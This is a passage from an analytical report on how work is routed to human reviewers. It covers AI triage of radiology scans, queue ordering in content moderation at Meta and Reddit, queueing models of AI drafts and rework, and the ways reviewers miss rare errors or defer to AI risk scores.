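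Treating stroke patients 11 minutes sooner could leave about 3 in every 100 with less disability. This estimate scales down an analysis used in the 2023 FDA framework, in which treatment 15 minutes sooner helped about 4 in 100. A trial with 243 patients is far too small to detect such a difference, so the case that triage reduces disability still rests on combining the 11-minute saving with that analysis.

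Some more direct evidence comes from patients with brain haemorrhages. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which their average hospital stay fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after a hospital introduced AI triage (p = 0.032). Earlier treatment might prevent complications that prolong stays. But the study compared patients before and after the change, and hospitals often shorten stays for other reasons. A reduction of more than a day also seems a lot to attribute to reading scans earlier.

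There is even less evidence on diagnostic accuracy. Reviews often report how well a triage program detects urgent conditions, but that doesn't show whether radiologists miss more or fewer of them when they use it. For example, a radiologist might look less closely at a scan the program has sent to the back of the list.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) measured turnaround time but not accuracy in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again in an order set by AI, using software that helped write the reports. Average turnaround, counted from the start of the reading session, fell 90.6%, from 876 minutes to 82.

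Triage can't explain most of that drop, because turnaround for normal X-rays, which triage puts last, also fell by 89%. Faster report writing must account for some of the drop, and differences between the two sessions may account for more. The effect of triage is easier to see within the AI session, where critical X-rays took 42 minutes on average and normal ones took 88, although there were only 28 critical ones.

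The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings in 47% of cases and added a finding in 3%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists were still checking the X-rays for themselves. But rejecting a wrong suggestion is easier than noticing something the AI left out, and the 3% doesn't show how many omissions the radiologists missed. Because the same radiologists had also reported on every X-ray without AI, the researchers could learn more by having an independent expert review the cases where the two reports disagree.

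## Ordering content moderation queues by expected harm

Social media companies also reorder their review queues, but a few priority classes, like those hospitals use for scans, are too coarse for posts. A post does harm when people see it. An hour's delay matters little for a post that ten people will read and a lot for one that is spreading fast, and a quiet post can take off while it waits. The expected cost of leaving a post up for another minute is roughly

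chance that it breaks the rules × severity × views per minute

where severity is a number the company assigns to each type of violation. Companies often judge their moderation in similar terms. Facebook reports prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. For hate speech, this was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020, according to Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*.

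### Cost of delay divided by review time

Suppose a reviewer has three posts waiting. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of violation | Severity | Views per minute | Cost of delay per minute | Review time | Cost of delay ÷ review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long video | 90% | 1 | 10 | 9 | 6 minutes | 1.5 |
| Text post | 30% | 1 | 20 | 6 | 1 minute | 6 |
| Photo | 50% | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2 minutes | 8 |

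The best order, given by the last column, is photo, text post, video. Counting each post's expected harm until its review ends, the total is 16 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 9 × 9 = 131. Starting with the post most likely to break the rules gives 236, and taking the quickest reviews first gives 135. Ranking by cost of delay alone gives 158, because the text post has to wait for the long video.

The rule works because any order that breaks it contains two neighbouring items that the reviewer could swap to reduce the total harm. For example, if the photo goes first, the text post waits two extra minutes, which adds 12 to the total harm. If the text post goes first, the photo waits one extra minute, which adds 16.

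Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ is the number of such reviews a person can finish per minute. It is optimal when each job's cost of delay is known and constant. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) adds that a general version is close to optimal in very busy systems when costs rise faster the longer a job waits.

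Content moderation doesn't meet these conditions. Makhijani and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, point out that views can level off, nobody knows a post's severity until someone reviews it, and more posts arrive than reviewers can handle. Views also come in bursts, so a company has to choose how many minutes to measure them over, and the theory doesn't help with that choice. The rule is still a sensible starting point, but no one has proved it is the best one for a platform.

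### How Meta picks a reviewer's next post

In 2018, software sent each reported Facebook post to a team chosen by language or type of violation, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). In August 2020, Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system that ranked posts by virality, severity and likelihood of violation instead of just taking them in order of arrival. Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* (2020) dated the change to November, so the company may have introduced it gradually. Facebook also merged users' reports with posts flagged by its own models before ranking them (VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*).

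When a reviewer becomes free in QUEST, a simulator that Facebook described in March 2021, the system first chooses a segment, which is a group of related queues. It then chooses a queue that the reviewer has the language and training for, and takes the highest-ranked post in it. The ranking therefore only compares posts that this person can review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, updated in January 2022, describes the same two stages.

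The simulator scores each review by its "review value", the rate of bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time, so it is close to the cμ rule. Park and colleagues' measure of the same name also included whether a reviewer could correct the error.

Facebook needed a simulator because its reviewers work on several queues, so a new ranking in one queue changes the waits in others and makes an ordinary experiment unreliable. The simulator, QUEST, replays past posts with their actual view counts, review times and reviewers' shifts, and lets managers change one part of the system. In one example, a simulated move of a queue to a review centre in Texas raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and average turnaround from about 3 minutes to 22.

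Ranking formulas have similar trade-offs. For posts that might need urgent escalation, Makhijani and colleagues tested

priority = chance of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time

A larger α meant fewer missed deadlines but longer waits for urgent posts, a trade-off similar to that of the waiting limit in the chest X-ray simulation.

They also compared two ways of choosing between three segments, A, B and C, where A and C contained most of the valuable reviews. When reviewers were scarce, taking all of A first, then B, then C produced more review value. With more reviewers, giving B a fixed 40% of the picks and sharing the rest between A and C worked better, because reviewers could start on C before clearing B. A company that hires more reviewers may therefore need a new ranking rule. The charts use simulated data and omit the values on their vertical axes, so they show the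 direction of these effects but not their size.

### Integrity value and risk scores that go out of date

Meta's later system aims to maximise integrity value, which measures the benefit of taking down a post that breaks the rules. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, define it as

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Posts that break no rule have a severity of zero. The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from dropping to the bottom. If the constant is 10,000, a mildly harmful post with 100,000 predicted views and a severity of 1 has an integrity value of 110,000. A terrorist recruitment post with 200 predicted views and a severity of 20 has a value of 204,000, but would have only 4,000 without the constant.

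To rank posts before anyone has reviewed them, Meta has to predict their severity. It has many risk models, from large classifiers to simple lists of phrases, and their scores aren't comparable. They also go out of date as people find new wordings to avoid detection. The system handles this in four steps:

1. For each model and each range of scores, it compares recent scores with the severity that reviewers found, and calculates a correction factor: Σ(score × severity) ÷ Σ(score²).
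2. It raises the factor slightly when few reviewed posts support it, so that a new or uncertain model gets some of its posts reviewed.
3. It multiplies each of a post's scores by the matching factor and uses the highest result as the predicted severity.
4. It updates the factors every five minutes and gives less weight to older decisions.

Suppose a nudity model scores one post 0.8 and a hate-speech model scores another 0.4. If reviewers found an average severity of 1 for posts with that nudity score and 3 for posts with that hate-speech score, the factors (severity divided by score) are 1.25 and 7.5. Other things being equal, the hate-speech post then ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

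The second step is a standard method from research on bandits, which are problems where a system learns about an option only by trying it. This method proved useful after the 2021 European football final, when people used certain emojis to abuse black players. Meta quickly wrote a rule that flagged those emojis in posts about football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the rule.

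The final ranking follows the cμ rule and orders posts by how fast their integrity value is changing. A post that is gaining views quickly ranks above an equally severe one that has already received most of its views.

Meta compared this system with its previous one, a single model for all types of violation, from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled about 960,000 posts with the new system and 1.2 million with the old one. Integrity value was 13% higher for the same reviewer capacity (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%), so the true gain could be very small. The researchers dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway because of world events, which may have removed some of the markets where trends were shifting fastest. The paper's account of the test doesn't explain how Meta dealt with the spillovers between queues that Makhijani and colleagues had warned about.

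Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. At 2,000 hours per reviewer, that is 390 people, or 2.6% of Meta's roughly 15,000 reviewers. It would be surprising if 2.6% more reviewing produced 13% more value, since reviewers should already be taking the posts most worth reviewing first. The estimate may cover only part of the workforce.

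These systems are now several years old, and Meta hasn't published a replacement in the same detail. A Meta statement updated in November 2024 still lists severity, virality and likelihood of violation as the main factors. In August 2026, Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, described ranking by recent views as existing practice, although they cite the 2022 paper for it. Meta probably still uses the same broad approach, but the formulas may have changed.

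### Which posts should join the queue at all

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model three decisions together: whether to leave a new post up or take it down for now, whether to send it to reviewers, and which post in the queue they should review next.

In this model, the AI can identify a post's type but not how harmful the individual post is. Without a review, the best it can do is treat all posts of that type alike. Leaving them up lets the harmful ones do damage, and taking them down loses the benefit of the good ones. A review could avoid the smaller of these two losses.

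Ordering a queue by expected harm differs from sending reviewers the posts closest to the borderline. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm an hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. The type is exactly on the borderline, but leaving all its posts up allows only 0.05 units of harm per post per hour. For another type, 80% of posts do 1 unit of good an hour and 20% do 2 units of harm. These posts are clearly worth keeping on average, but leaving them all up allows 0.4 units of harm per post per hour. Reviewing a post of the second type is therefore worth eight times as much, yet a rule that sends only borderline posts to reviewers would choose the first.

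The decision to send a post to a reviewer should also depend on how many posts are already waiting. Many companies use fixed thresholds, which send the same kinds of posts to reviewers regardless of the queue. During a surge, most of a post's audience has already seen it by the time a reviewer reaches it, so the review prevents little harm. In quiet periods, fixed thresholds leave reviewers with spare time while the AI makes mistakes they could have corrected.

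Lykouris and Weng instead admit a post only when

weight × loss per hour × hours the post stays active > number of similar posts already waiting

The longer the queue, the more valuable a review must be for another post to join it. If posts stay active for 100 hours and the weight is 1, posts of the second type can join until 40 are waiting, but borderline posts can join only until 5 are waiting. Reviewers next take a post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

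They prove that this method copes better with posts that stay active for a long time. They measure each method by its regret, the gap between its average loss and that of an idealised system with the same reviewer capacity. The worst-case regret of methods that rely only on AI or only on people grows in proportion to how long posts stay active. The worst-case regret of their method grows with the square root of that time, so if posts stayed active four times as long, the limit on regret would roughly double instead of quadrupling.

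Selective labels are a further problem, because an AI that wrongly rates a type of post as harmless may never send one to a reviewer and so never be corrected. Adding a margin for uncertainty, as Meta does, helps but still counts only the benefit of reviewing the current post. If posts that use a new slang term are either nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless, the first few reviews can establish which, and the AI can then handle the rest by itself. Those reviews are therefore worth far more than the harm in the posts reviewed.

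Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts like these. Its posts are reviewed first, but it holds only one at a time, so it can't take up much of the reviewers' capacity. In their simulations, the full method does better than rules that ignore congestion or the future benefit of labels. But the model assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm. A wrong decision would keep up a harmful post or remove a harmless one, and would also give the AI a wrong label to learn from.

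### Waiting to see which posts spread

Nobody knows in advance how many views a post will get, but waiting briefly can give a good indication. Gocmen and colleagues use a small example to show why waiting can be worthwhile. One text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer has time for only one post per period. The text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video causes 3 units in its first period, then is equally likely to stop spreading or to cause 6 units in each of the next four periods.

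Reviewers following the usual rules always take the new video, because its current harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10) are both higher than a text post's. They never get to the text posts, each of which does 10 in total harm. A better plan is to leave each video for one period and review it only if it spreads. Half the time it doesn't, and the reviewer can take a new text post. This lowers the average harm per period from 10 to 8, with 3 from the waiting videos and 5 from the text posts nobody reviews.

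Gocmen and colleagues' algorithm assigns a penalty, γ, to each review. For each post, it adds the harm from leaving the post in the queue for the current period to the expected future loss. That future loss can't exceed γ at any later point, because the post could be reviewed then for a penalty of γ. Reviewers get the posts with the highest totals first. The researchers prove that this comes close to the best possible result in large systems with more posts than reviewers can handle.

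The exact calculation would be difficult on a real platform, so they also give a simpler version that caps the predicted views. The table compares it with three earlier rules, all of which multiply by the chance of violation.

| Rule | What it multiplies by the chance of violation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | Nothing | LinkedIn |
| Velocity | Views in the last period | Meta |
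| Predicted views | Expected remaining views | Considered in Facebook's simulator |
| Capped prediction | Views in the last period + expected remaining views, capped at γ | Simulations only |

The cap matters for posts with a small chance of reaching a very large audience. Suppose a video has a 1% chance of getting 10 million more views and will otherwise get 10,000. It can expect 109,900 more views on average, which puts it ahead of an equally suspicious post that will reliably get 50,000. With a cap of 1 million views, the video's average falls to 19,900 and the other post goes first. If the video does start to spread widely, a reviewer can still get to it.

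Gocmen and colleagues tested the rules on daily view counts for 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough simulated reviewers to check 1% to 20% of the videos. The capped rule led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than the other rules. It could match the velocity and predicted-views rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. Each review took the same time in the simulation, so the researchers describe this as a saving in reviewer hours.

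The view counts were real, but the researchers assigned the chances of violation at random, evenly between 0 and 100%. About half the videos therefore broke the rules, regardless of popularity. The advantage remained when the researchers made the violation estimates less accurate, but it was smaller in a simulation of online advertisements. No platform has reported a live test. A delay that works with daily data might be too long for a post that spreads within an hour.

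### How Reddit's moderators order their queues

Reddit relies heavily on volunteer moderators, who can usually choose what to review next. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 communities. Of the 106 who used Reddit's review queue, 56 worked through it in sequence at least part of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still active, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer.

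Of the rest, some began with user reports, and others with posts that automatic filters had hidden, so that legitimate ones could reappear quickly. Some put posts before comments because more people see posts, but others did the reverse because comments are more likely to contain personal attacks. A few cleared the easy cases first and then turned to older or more serious ones. The survey recruited through forums for moderators and used open questions, so these answers show the range of methods better than how common each is.

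Reviewing items in sequence is often reasonable at this scale. One moderator usually had fewer than 150 items and could clear them in under ten minutes, so a better order would save little, as in a quiet radiology department.

A shared ranking could also lead moderators to duplicate each other's work more often if everyone started with the most harmful post. Nearly three-quarters of the moderators had already worked on the same item as a colleague by accident, and some started in the middle or at the far end of the queue to avoid this. Software can prevent the duplication by assigning each post to one person, as Meta's does. Review times would be hard to predict too, because more than 84% of moderators at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context.

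### Harm prevented and correct decisions

The evidence for these ranking methods mostly concerns harm prevented and doesn't show whether reviewers made more correct decisions. In Avadhanula and colleagues' test, violations that reviewers missed apparently added nothing to integrity value, so the 13% gain already accounts for them. But harmless posts that reviewers wrongly removed would have counted as harm prevented, so more wrongful removals could raise the figure, as could better ranking. The paper doesn't report how often either system's reviewers were wrong.

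Meta regularly audits a sample of its reviewers' decisions to check their accuracy, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. Makhijani and colleagues also describe CLARA, a separate tool that estimates how often reviewers make each type of error. Publishing those estimates for the old and new rankings would show whether the order of the queue affected accuracy.

Delay also harms people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed, and integrity value doesn't count that harm. Lykouris and Weng include the loss from removing good posts, and the Reddit moderators who check filtered posts first are trying to reduce it. Meta has a separate system that gives some posts extra review when wrongly removing them would be especially serious (Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*).

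Those extra reviews have their own queue. In a case included in CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, Meta removed a news outlet's post and then sent it to a channel for possible further review. Nobody reviewed it again, because Meta had allocated too little capacity to that market and other posts in the queue had higher priority scores.

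## How congestion, rework and rare errors change what reviewers catch

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors whichever outputs they get. But routing changes the length of the queue, how often the outputs in it are wrong, and what a reviewer knows about an output before reading it. Each of these can change what share of errors the reviewer catches.

### When faster tasks make a longer queue

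AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the wait, because a few of its mistakes take a long time to fix. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows this with a model of one team that handles tasks in order of arrival. The team either does each task by hand or reviews an AI draft. If an error gets past the review, the same team has to fix it later as rework.

The average wait follows the same formula as for scans without triage, λV ÷ [2(1 − ρ)], where V is the average of the squared working times. Squaring gives rare long jobs a lot of weight.

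Suppose the team can do one hour of work per hour. A manual task takes exactly 1 hour. An AI draft takes 0.2 hours to review, and one in ten then needs 4 hours of rework. Average work per task falls from 1 hour to 0.6 (0.2 + 0.1 × 4), but V rises from 1 to 1.8 (0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 4.2²). The last column of the table shows a slower review that takes 0.4 hours and halves the share of drafts that need rework.

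| | Manual | AI draft, quick review | AI draft, slower review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average work per task | 1 hour | 0.6 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | 0.50 hours | 0.64 hours | 0.40 hours |
| Average wait at 0.9 tasks an hour | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.1 hours |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, quick review lengthens the average wait even though the team has 40% less work. At 0.9 tasks an hour, quick review shortens the wait because the manual team is close to its limit, and the saving in work outweighs the occasional long repair. Quick and manual review have the same average wait at 0.67 tasks an hour.

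The slower review takes the same average amount of work as the quick one but leads to shorter waits, because it replaces some long repairs with a little extra checking on every draft. A manager who looked only at review time would prefer the quick review.

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait is longer, but turnaround still falls from 1.5 hours to 1.24 because the work itself is shorter. Turnaround at that rate hardly changes in Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, where AI shortens the average task only from 1 hour to 0.85.

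The model also assumes that the team does rework immediately while other work waits. If rework came back later, at random times, the team could review new drafts first. The formulas for two priority classes give new drafts an average wait of 0.46 hours in that case, slightly less than for manual tasks. Putting short reviews ahead of long repairs could solve the problem, unless the repairs are urgent.

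AI agents may also submit work in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to worsen AI's disadvantage, but their approximation suggests the opposite. If the gaps between tasks were three times as variable, by the squared measure in their formula, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be about 1.5 hours for manual work and 0.9 hours for AI drafts with the quick review. This is because bursts add more to the wait when the average task is long.

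An overloaded team that receives 1.2 tasks per hour falls further behind if it does them all by hand. It can keep up only if AI drafts at least 42% of the tasks, and this works only because review and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. If another department did the rework, the team would record 0.2 hours per AI-drafted task, a third of the true figure.

All of this is theory, since Bartolucci and Vivo had no data from a working team and the numbers in the table are invented. A company could check whether the model applies by recording the hours each task takes, including any rework weeks later.

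### Why busy reviewers check less

In a second version of the model, reviewers decide how long to spend on each draft. The chance that an error remains after r hours of review is

p(r) = p<sub>∞</sub> + (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>∞</sub>) × e<sup>−κr</sup>

where p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of an error before review, p<sub>∞</sub> is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ is how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Each extra minute of review therefore achieves less than the one before.

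Let θ be the cost of an hour of reviewer time, including the delay to everything else in the queue, and K the loss if an error escapes. If p<sub>∞</sub> is zero, the cheapest policy is to review a draft only when its chance of error is above

θ ÷ (κ × K)

and to stop once the remaining risk has fallen to that level.

Suppose this threshold is 5% in a quiet week, and every five minutes of review halves the remaining risk. A draft with a 40% chance of error gets 15 minutes, which brings its risk down to 5%. If a longer queue doubles the cost of reviewer time, the threshold rises to 10%. The same draft then gets only 10 minutes and goes out with a 10% risk, and a draft with an 8% chance of error gets no review at all. Reviewers who behave like this are minimising total cost, rather than being lazy or tired.

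In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. Reviewers then have more to check, so the queue grows, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, and reviewers become less careful even though more of the drafts are wrong.

This result depends on K staying fixed as reviewer time becomes more valuable. If an error's only consequence is rework by the same busy team, K rises in step with the value of their time and the threshold doesn't move. The incentive to check less is therefore strongest when someone else bears the damage, such as a customer or another department, or when the rework arrives in a quieter week.

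The Australian government framework described earlier recommends a workload cap for each tier of risk. In the model, a cap keeps the queue short only if less work arrives. Slowing the AI from 0.9 tasks an hour to 0.7 would cut the wait with the quick review from 1.8 hours to 1.1. If the AI kept producing at the same rate, the extra work would pile up elsewhere or go out without review.

The field evidence on lighter loads is mixed. Vercel's reviewers were about as likely to approve high-risk changes with barely a look after their load fell as before, while Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, possibly from fatigue. Neither study compared reviewers with and without workload caps. A company could make that comparison by randomly assigning reviewers different caps and putting the same known errors in every queue.

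Making outputs quicker to check should also help. In the formula, doubling κ halves the threshold, which would cancel the effect of the longer queue in the example. Links to sources and good automated tests might speed up checking, though how much would depend on the work.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of images, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. This is probably because people become more reluctant to say they have found something and stop searching sooner, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026).

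Professionals also miss more errors when errors are rare. The study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* inserted known cases into the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist practice. With those cases included, about 1% of the practice's mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed more of the cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was much more common. None of them reported recognising an inserted case.

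Filtering out the safe outputs should therefore help reviewers catch errors, because errors become more common in what remains. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, routing raises the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong from 5% to about 11%. Interpolating between Wolfe and colleagues' figures suggests that reviewers would then miss about 15% of the errors they see, down from about 20%. About 12 errors would escape, roughly halfway between the 14 if reviewers hadn't improved and the 10 if they had checked everything. This is only a rough guide, because searching an image for an object is quite different from checking a contract or a code change.

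A filter also leaves reviewers with harder cases, which could cancel the benefit. These experiments can't show whether it would, because they varied how often targets appeared, not how hard they were to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a design closer to a filtered queue. Radiologists read sets of mammograms with as many cancers as healthy cases, first without AI and later with it. But that share of cancers is much higher than most risk scores could produce.

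Some types of error stay rare even in a filtered queue. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches and found that people are especially likely to miss extremely rare items. They note that one sign of breast cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. Similarly, a tenth of the outputs in a queue could be wrong while one dangerous kind of mistake appears only once in several thousand outputs.

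Errors are rare among the outputs that a filter marks as safe, so people who still read those outputs may be more likely to miss the errors. In MASAI, cancers were very rare among women with low risk scores, and the radiologists could see those scores. If rarity makes readers miss more, they should have missed more cancers among these women. The AI-supported group as a whole didn't have more interval cancers than the control group, so any extra misses were probably few, or the AI's help with other women made up for them.

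Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells, called blasts. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. A majority vote can only improve on individuals who identify blasts correctly more than half the time. When blasts were more common, larger groups missed fewer of them.

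### Planted errors and other remedies

A team can make errors seem more common by planting some. (The next section covers planting errors to measure how many errors reviewers catch.) Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which users learned after responding. Blasts (immature blood cells) appeared in either 20% or 50% of these images, depending on the group, and in 20% of the remaining images for every group.

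When blasts made up 20% of the planted images, users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. That change raised the share of blasts across all the images users saw from 20% to only 30%, so a moderate increase was enough to affect their errors.

Part of the effect may come from the prizes. For users who answered yes or no, prizes depended on accuracy on the images with known answers. When 20% of those were blasts, a user who always answered "no" would be 80% accurate, but when half were blasts, only 50% accurate. The balanced images therefore gave users more reason to avoid missing blasts, as well as making blasts seem more common. A company that scores reviewers on overall accuracy gives them the same reason to approve when in doubt, which it could remove by giving missed errors more weight.

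Planted errors need to look like the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets reliably reduced misses, mainly because people began looking for those targets' features. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback. If a company plants only wrong figures, its reviewers may get better at finding them but keep missing false conclusions.

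Planting can also cause too many false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it helped people find more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to 20%. People became more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from normal images. That rate would be far too high in cancer screening, where a false alarm means recalling a healthy woman. It might be acceptable in code review if the author can answer a mistaken comment in a minute.

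Epping and colleagues got a better result by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They averaged nine people's estimates for each image and corrected the results with

ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

where p is the estimate before correction, f is the estimate after it, and the images with known answers determine α and β. This helps because the group's estimates were too low. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with an average estimate of roughly 29% to 43% were in fact blasts, but a 50% cutoff would class them all as normal. When 20% of the planted images were blasts, correcting both individual and group estimates reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for groups that answered yes or no. False alarms were about 3%.

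Routing is meant to reduce the number of reviews, so few companies will want nine for every output. Correcting each person's estimates without also correcting the group's made the results worse, and individuals missed 58% of blasts. That figure also depends on the 50% cutoff. If missing an error does far more harm than a false alarm, a reviewer should flag an output at a much lower probability of error.

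A simpler idea is to change the question reviewers are asked. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this sharply reduced misses of rare targets. A company could similarly ask reviewers to name the most doubtful claim in each AI output before approving it. That would stop them from approving without reading, but the experiments used simple visual displays, so the company would need to test the approach on its own work.

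When clear targets grow rare, people can also become more willing to count ambiguous cases as targets, as they did in an earlier experiment discussed by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Their paper found that feedback influences whether people do this or miss more targets. This matters because reviewers of AI outputs may seldom learn whether something they approved was wrong. As AI improves, some may miss more errors while others start rejecting harmless outputs. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine the same question in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search. In real search jobs such as baggage screening, targets can appear in well below 1% of cases.

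### Seeing the AI's verdict first

A risk score can direct reviewers to likely problems, but it can also lead them to stop searching elsewhere. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms with computer prompts that marked suspicious areas. Correct prompts reduced misses, while wrong ones increased both misses and false alarms. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass outside the marked area.

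Whether to show reviewers the AI's marks therefore depends on what share of the errors it marks. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors without help, 90% of those the AI marks, and 50% of those it doesn't mark. If the AI marks 90% of errors, showing its marks raises the share caught to 86% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If it marks only 60%, the share falls to 74%. In this example, the marks help only if the AI marks more than 75% of the errors. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure its own by planting some errors that the AI marks and others that it doesn't.

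*The message matters* found that changing the wording of software's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. Labelling an output "low risk" may therefore affect reviewers differently from labelling it "not checked in detail", even when the underlying score is the same.

A label that makes an output seem safer than it is is probably worse than one that makes it seem riskier. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works through an example where finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten, and an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. When more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses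 about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers checking briefs with nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, they let none through. The test used one model with explicit costs, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people. The result is still relevant to companies that use an AI reviewer as a first filter and include a risk score in its instructions.

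People can miss many errors in AI text even when they aren't shown a score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. This result doesn't prove that the physicians trusted the AI too much, because errors in a colleague's message might be just as hard to spot.

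Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first judgment should reduce deference to it while keeping some of its benefit. PRAIM's alerts and MASAI's marks appeared only after a radiologist's first look at the mammogram, but neither study compared this with showing them from the start, so they can't show that the delay helped.

Hiding the score may also conceal only part of the AI's assessment, because if only high-risk outputs reach people, reviewers already know that the AI rated each one high-risk. Mixing in some randomly chosen low-risk outputs would make reviewers less certain of this, but would also make errors rarer in the queue. To weigh these two effects, a company could randomly vary both the mix and whether reviewers see the score.

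### What the Yale trial measured

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale that has become a popular example of human review making AI work worse, although the trial didn't study review in that sense. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026), for instance, describes reviewers who often edited the work of strong models back towards average.

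Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them professional tasks, such as evaluating vendor contracts. Some worked without AI, and the others could use one of 13 AI models through a chat window. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7. On the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it.

Merali also had the models do those tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. But people who used the best models scored about 4.35, no better than those who used weak ones. Merali concludes that people improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong ones worse.

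However, the participants never received those finished AI-only answers to review, because they came from separate runs. Participants decided for themselves what to ask the chatbot and how much of its reply to use, so someone who asked for help with one paragraph may never have seen an answer worth 6 points. In a summary of the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali acknowledges that the cause is unknown and that the experiment wasn't designed to find it.

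The incentives may also have encouraged people to use better models to finish faster instead of doing better work. Participants earned a fixed amount per task, with a bonus for grades of 5 or higher, so a grade of 6 paid no more than a 5, and finishing sooner raised their hourly pay. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Qi and Wang (2026) similarly argue in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* that the value of a stronger model depends on how it changes people's beliefs and effort.

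The plateau doesn't occur in every job, either. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested 300 professional translators and found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and made them 12.3% faster.

The trial does show that a model's score alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. To find out whether reviewers make good drafts worse, researchers would have to give reviewers finished drafts and have experts grade each one before and after editing. A company that keeps the AI's original drafts could do the same with a sample of its own work.

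## Testing a claimed time saving and auditing what nobody reviewed

Vendors of review-routing software and consultancies that recommend it often advertise larger time savings than randomised trials have found. To check such a claim, a buyer needs to know which measure of time fell, what it was compared with, whether the cases compared were similar, and how many errors went uncaught.

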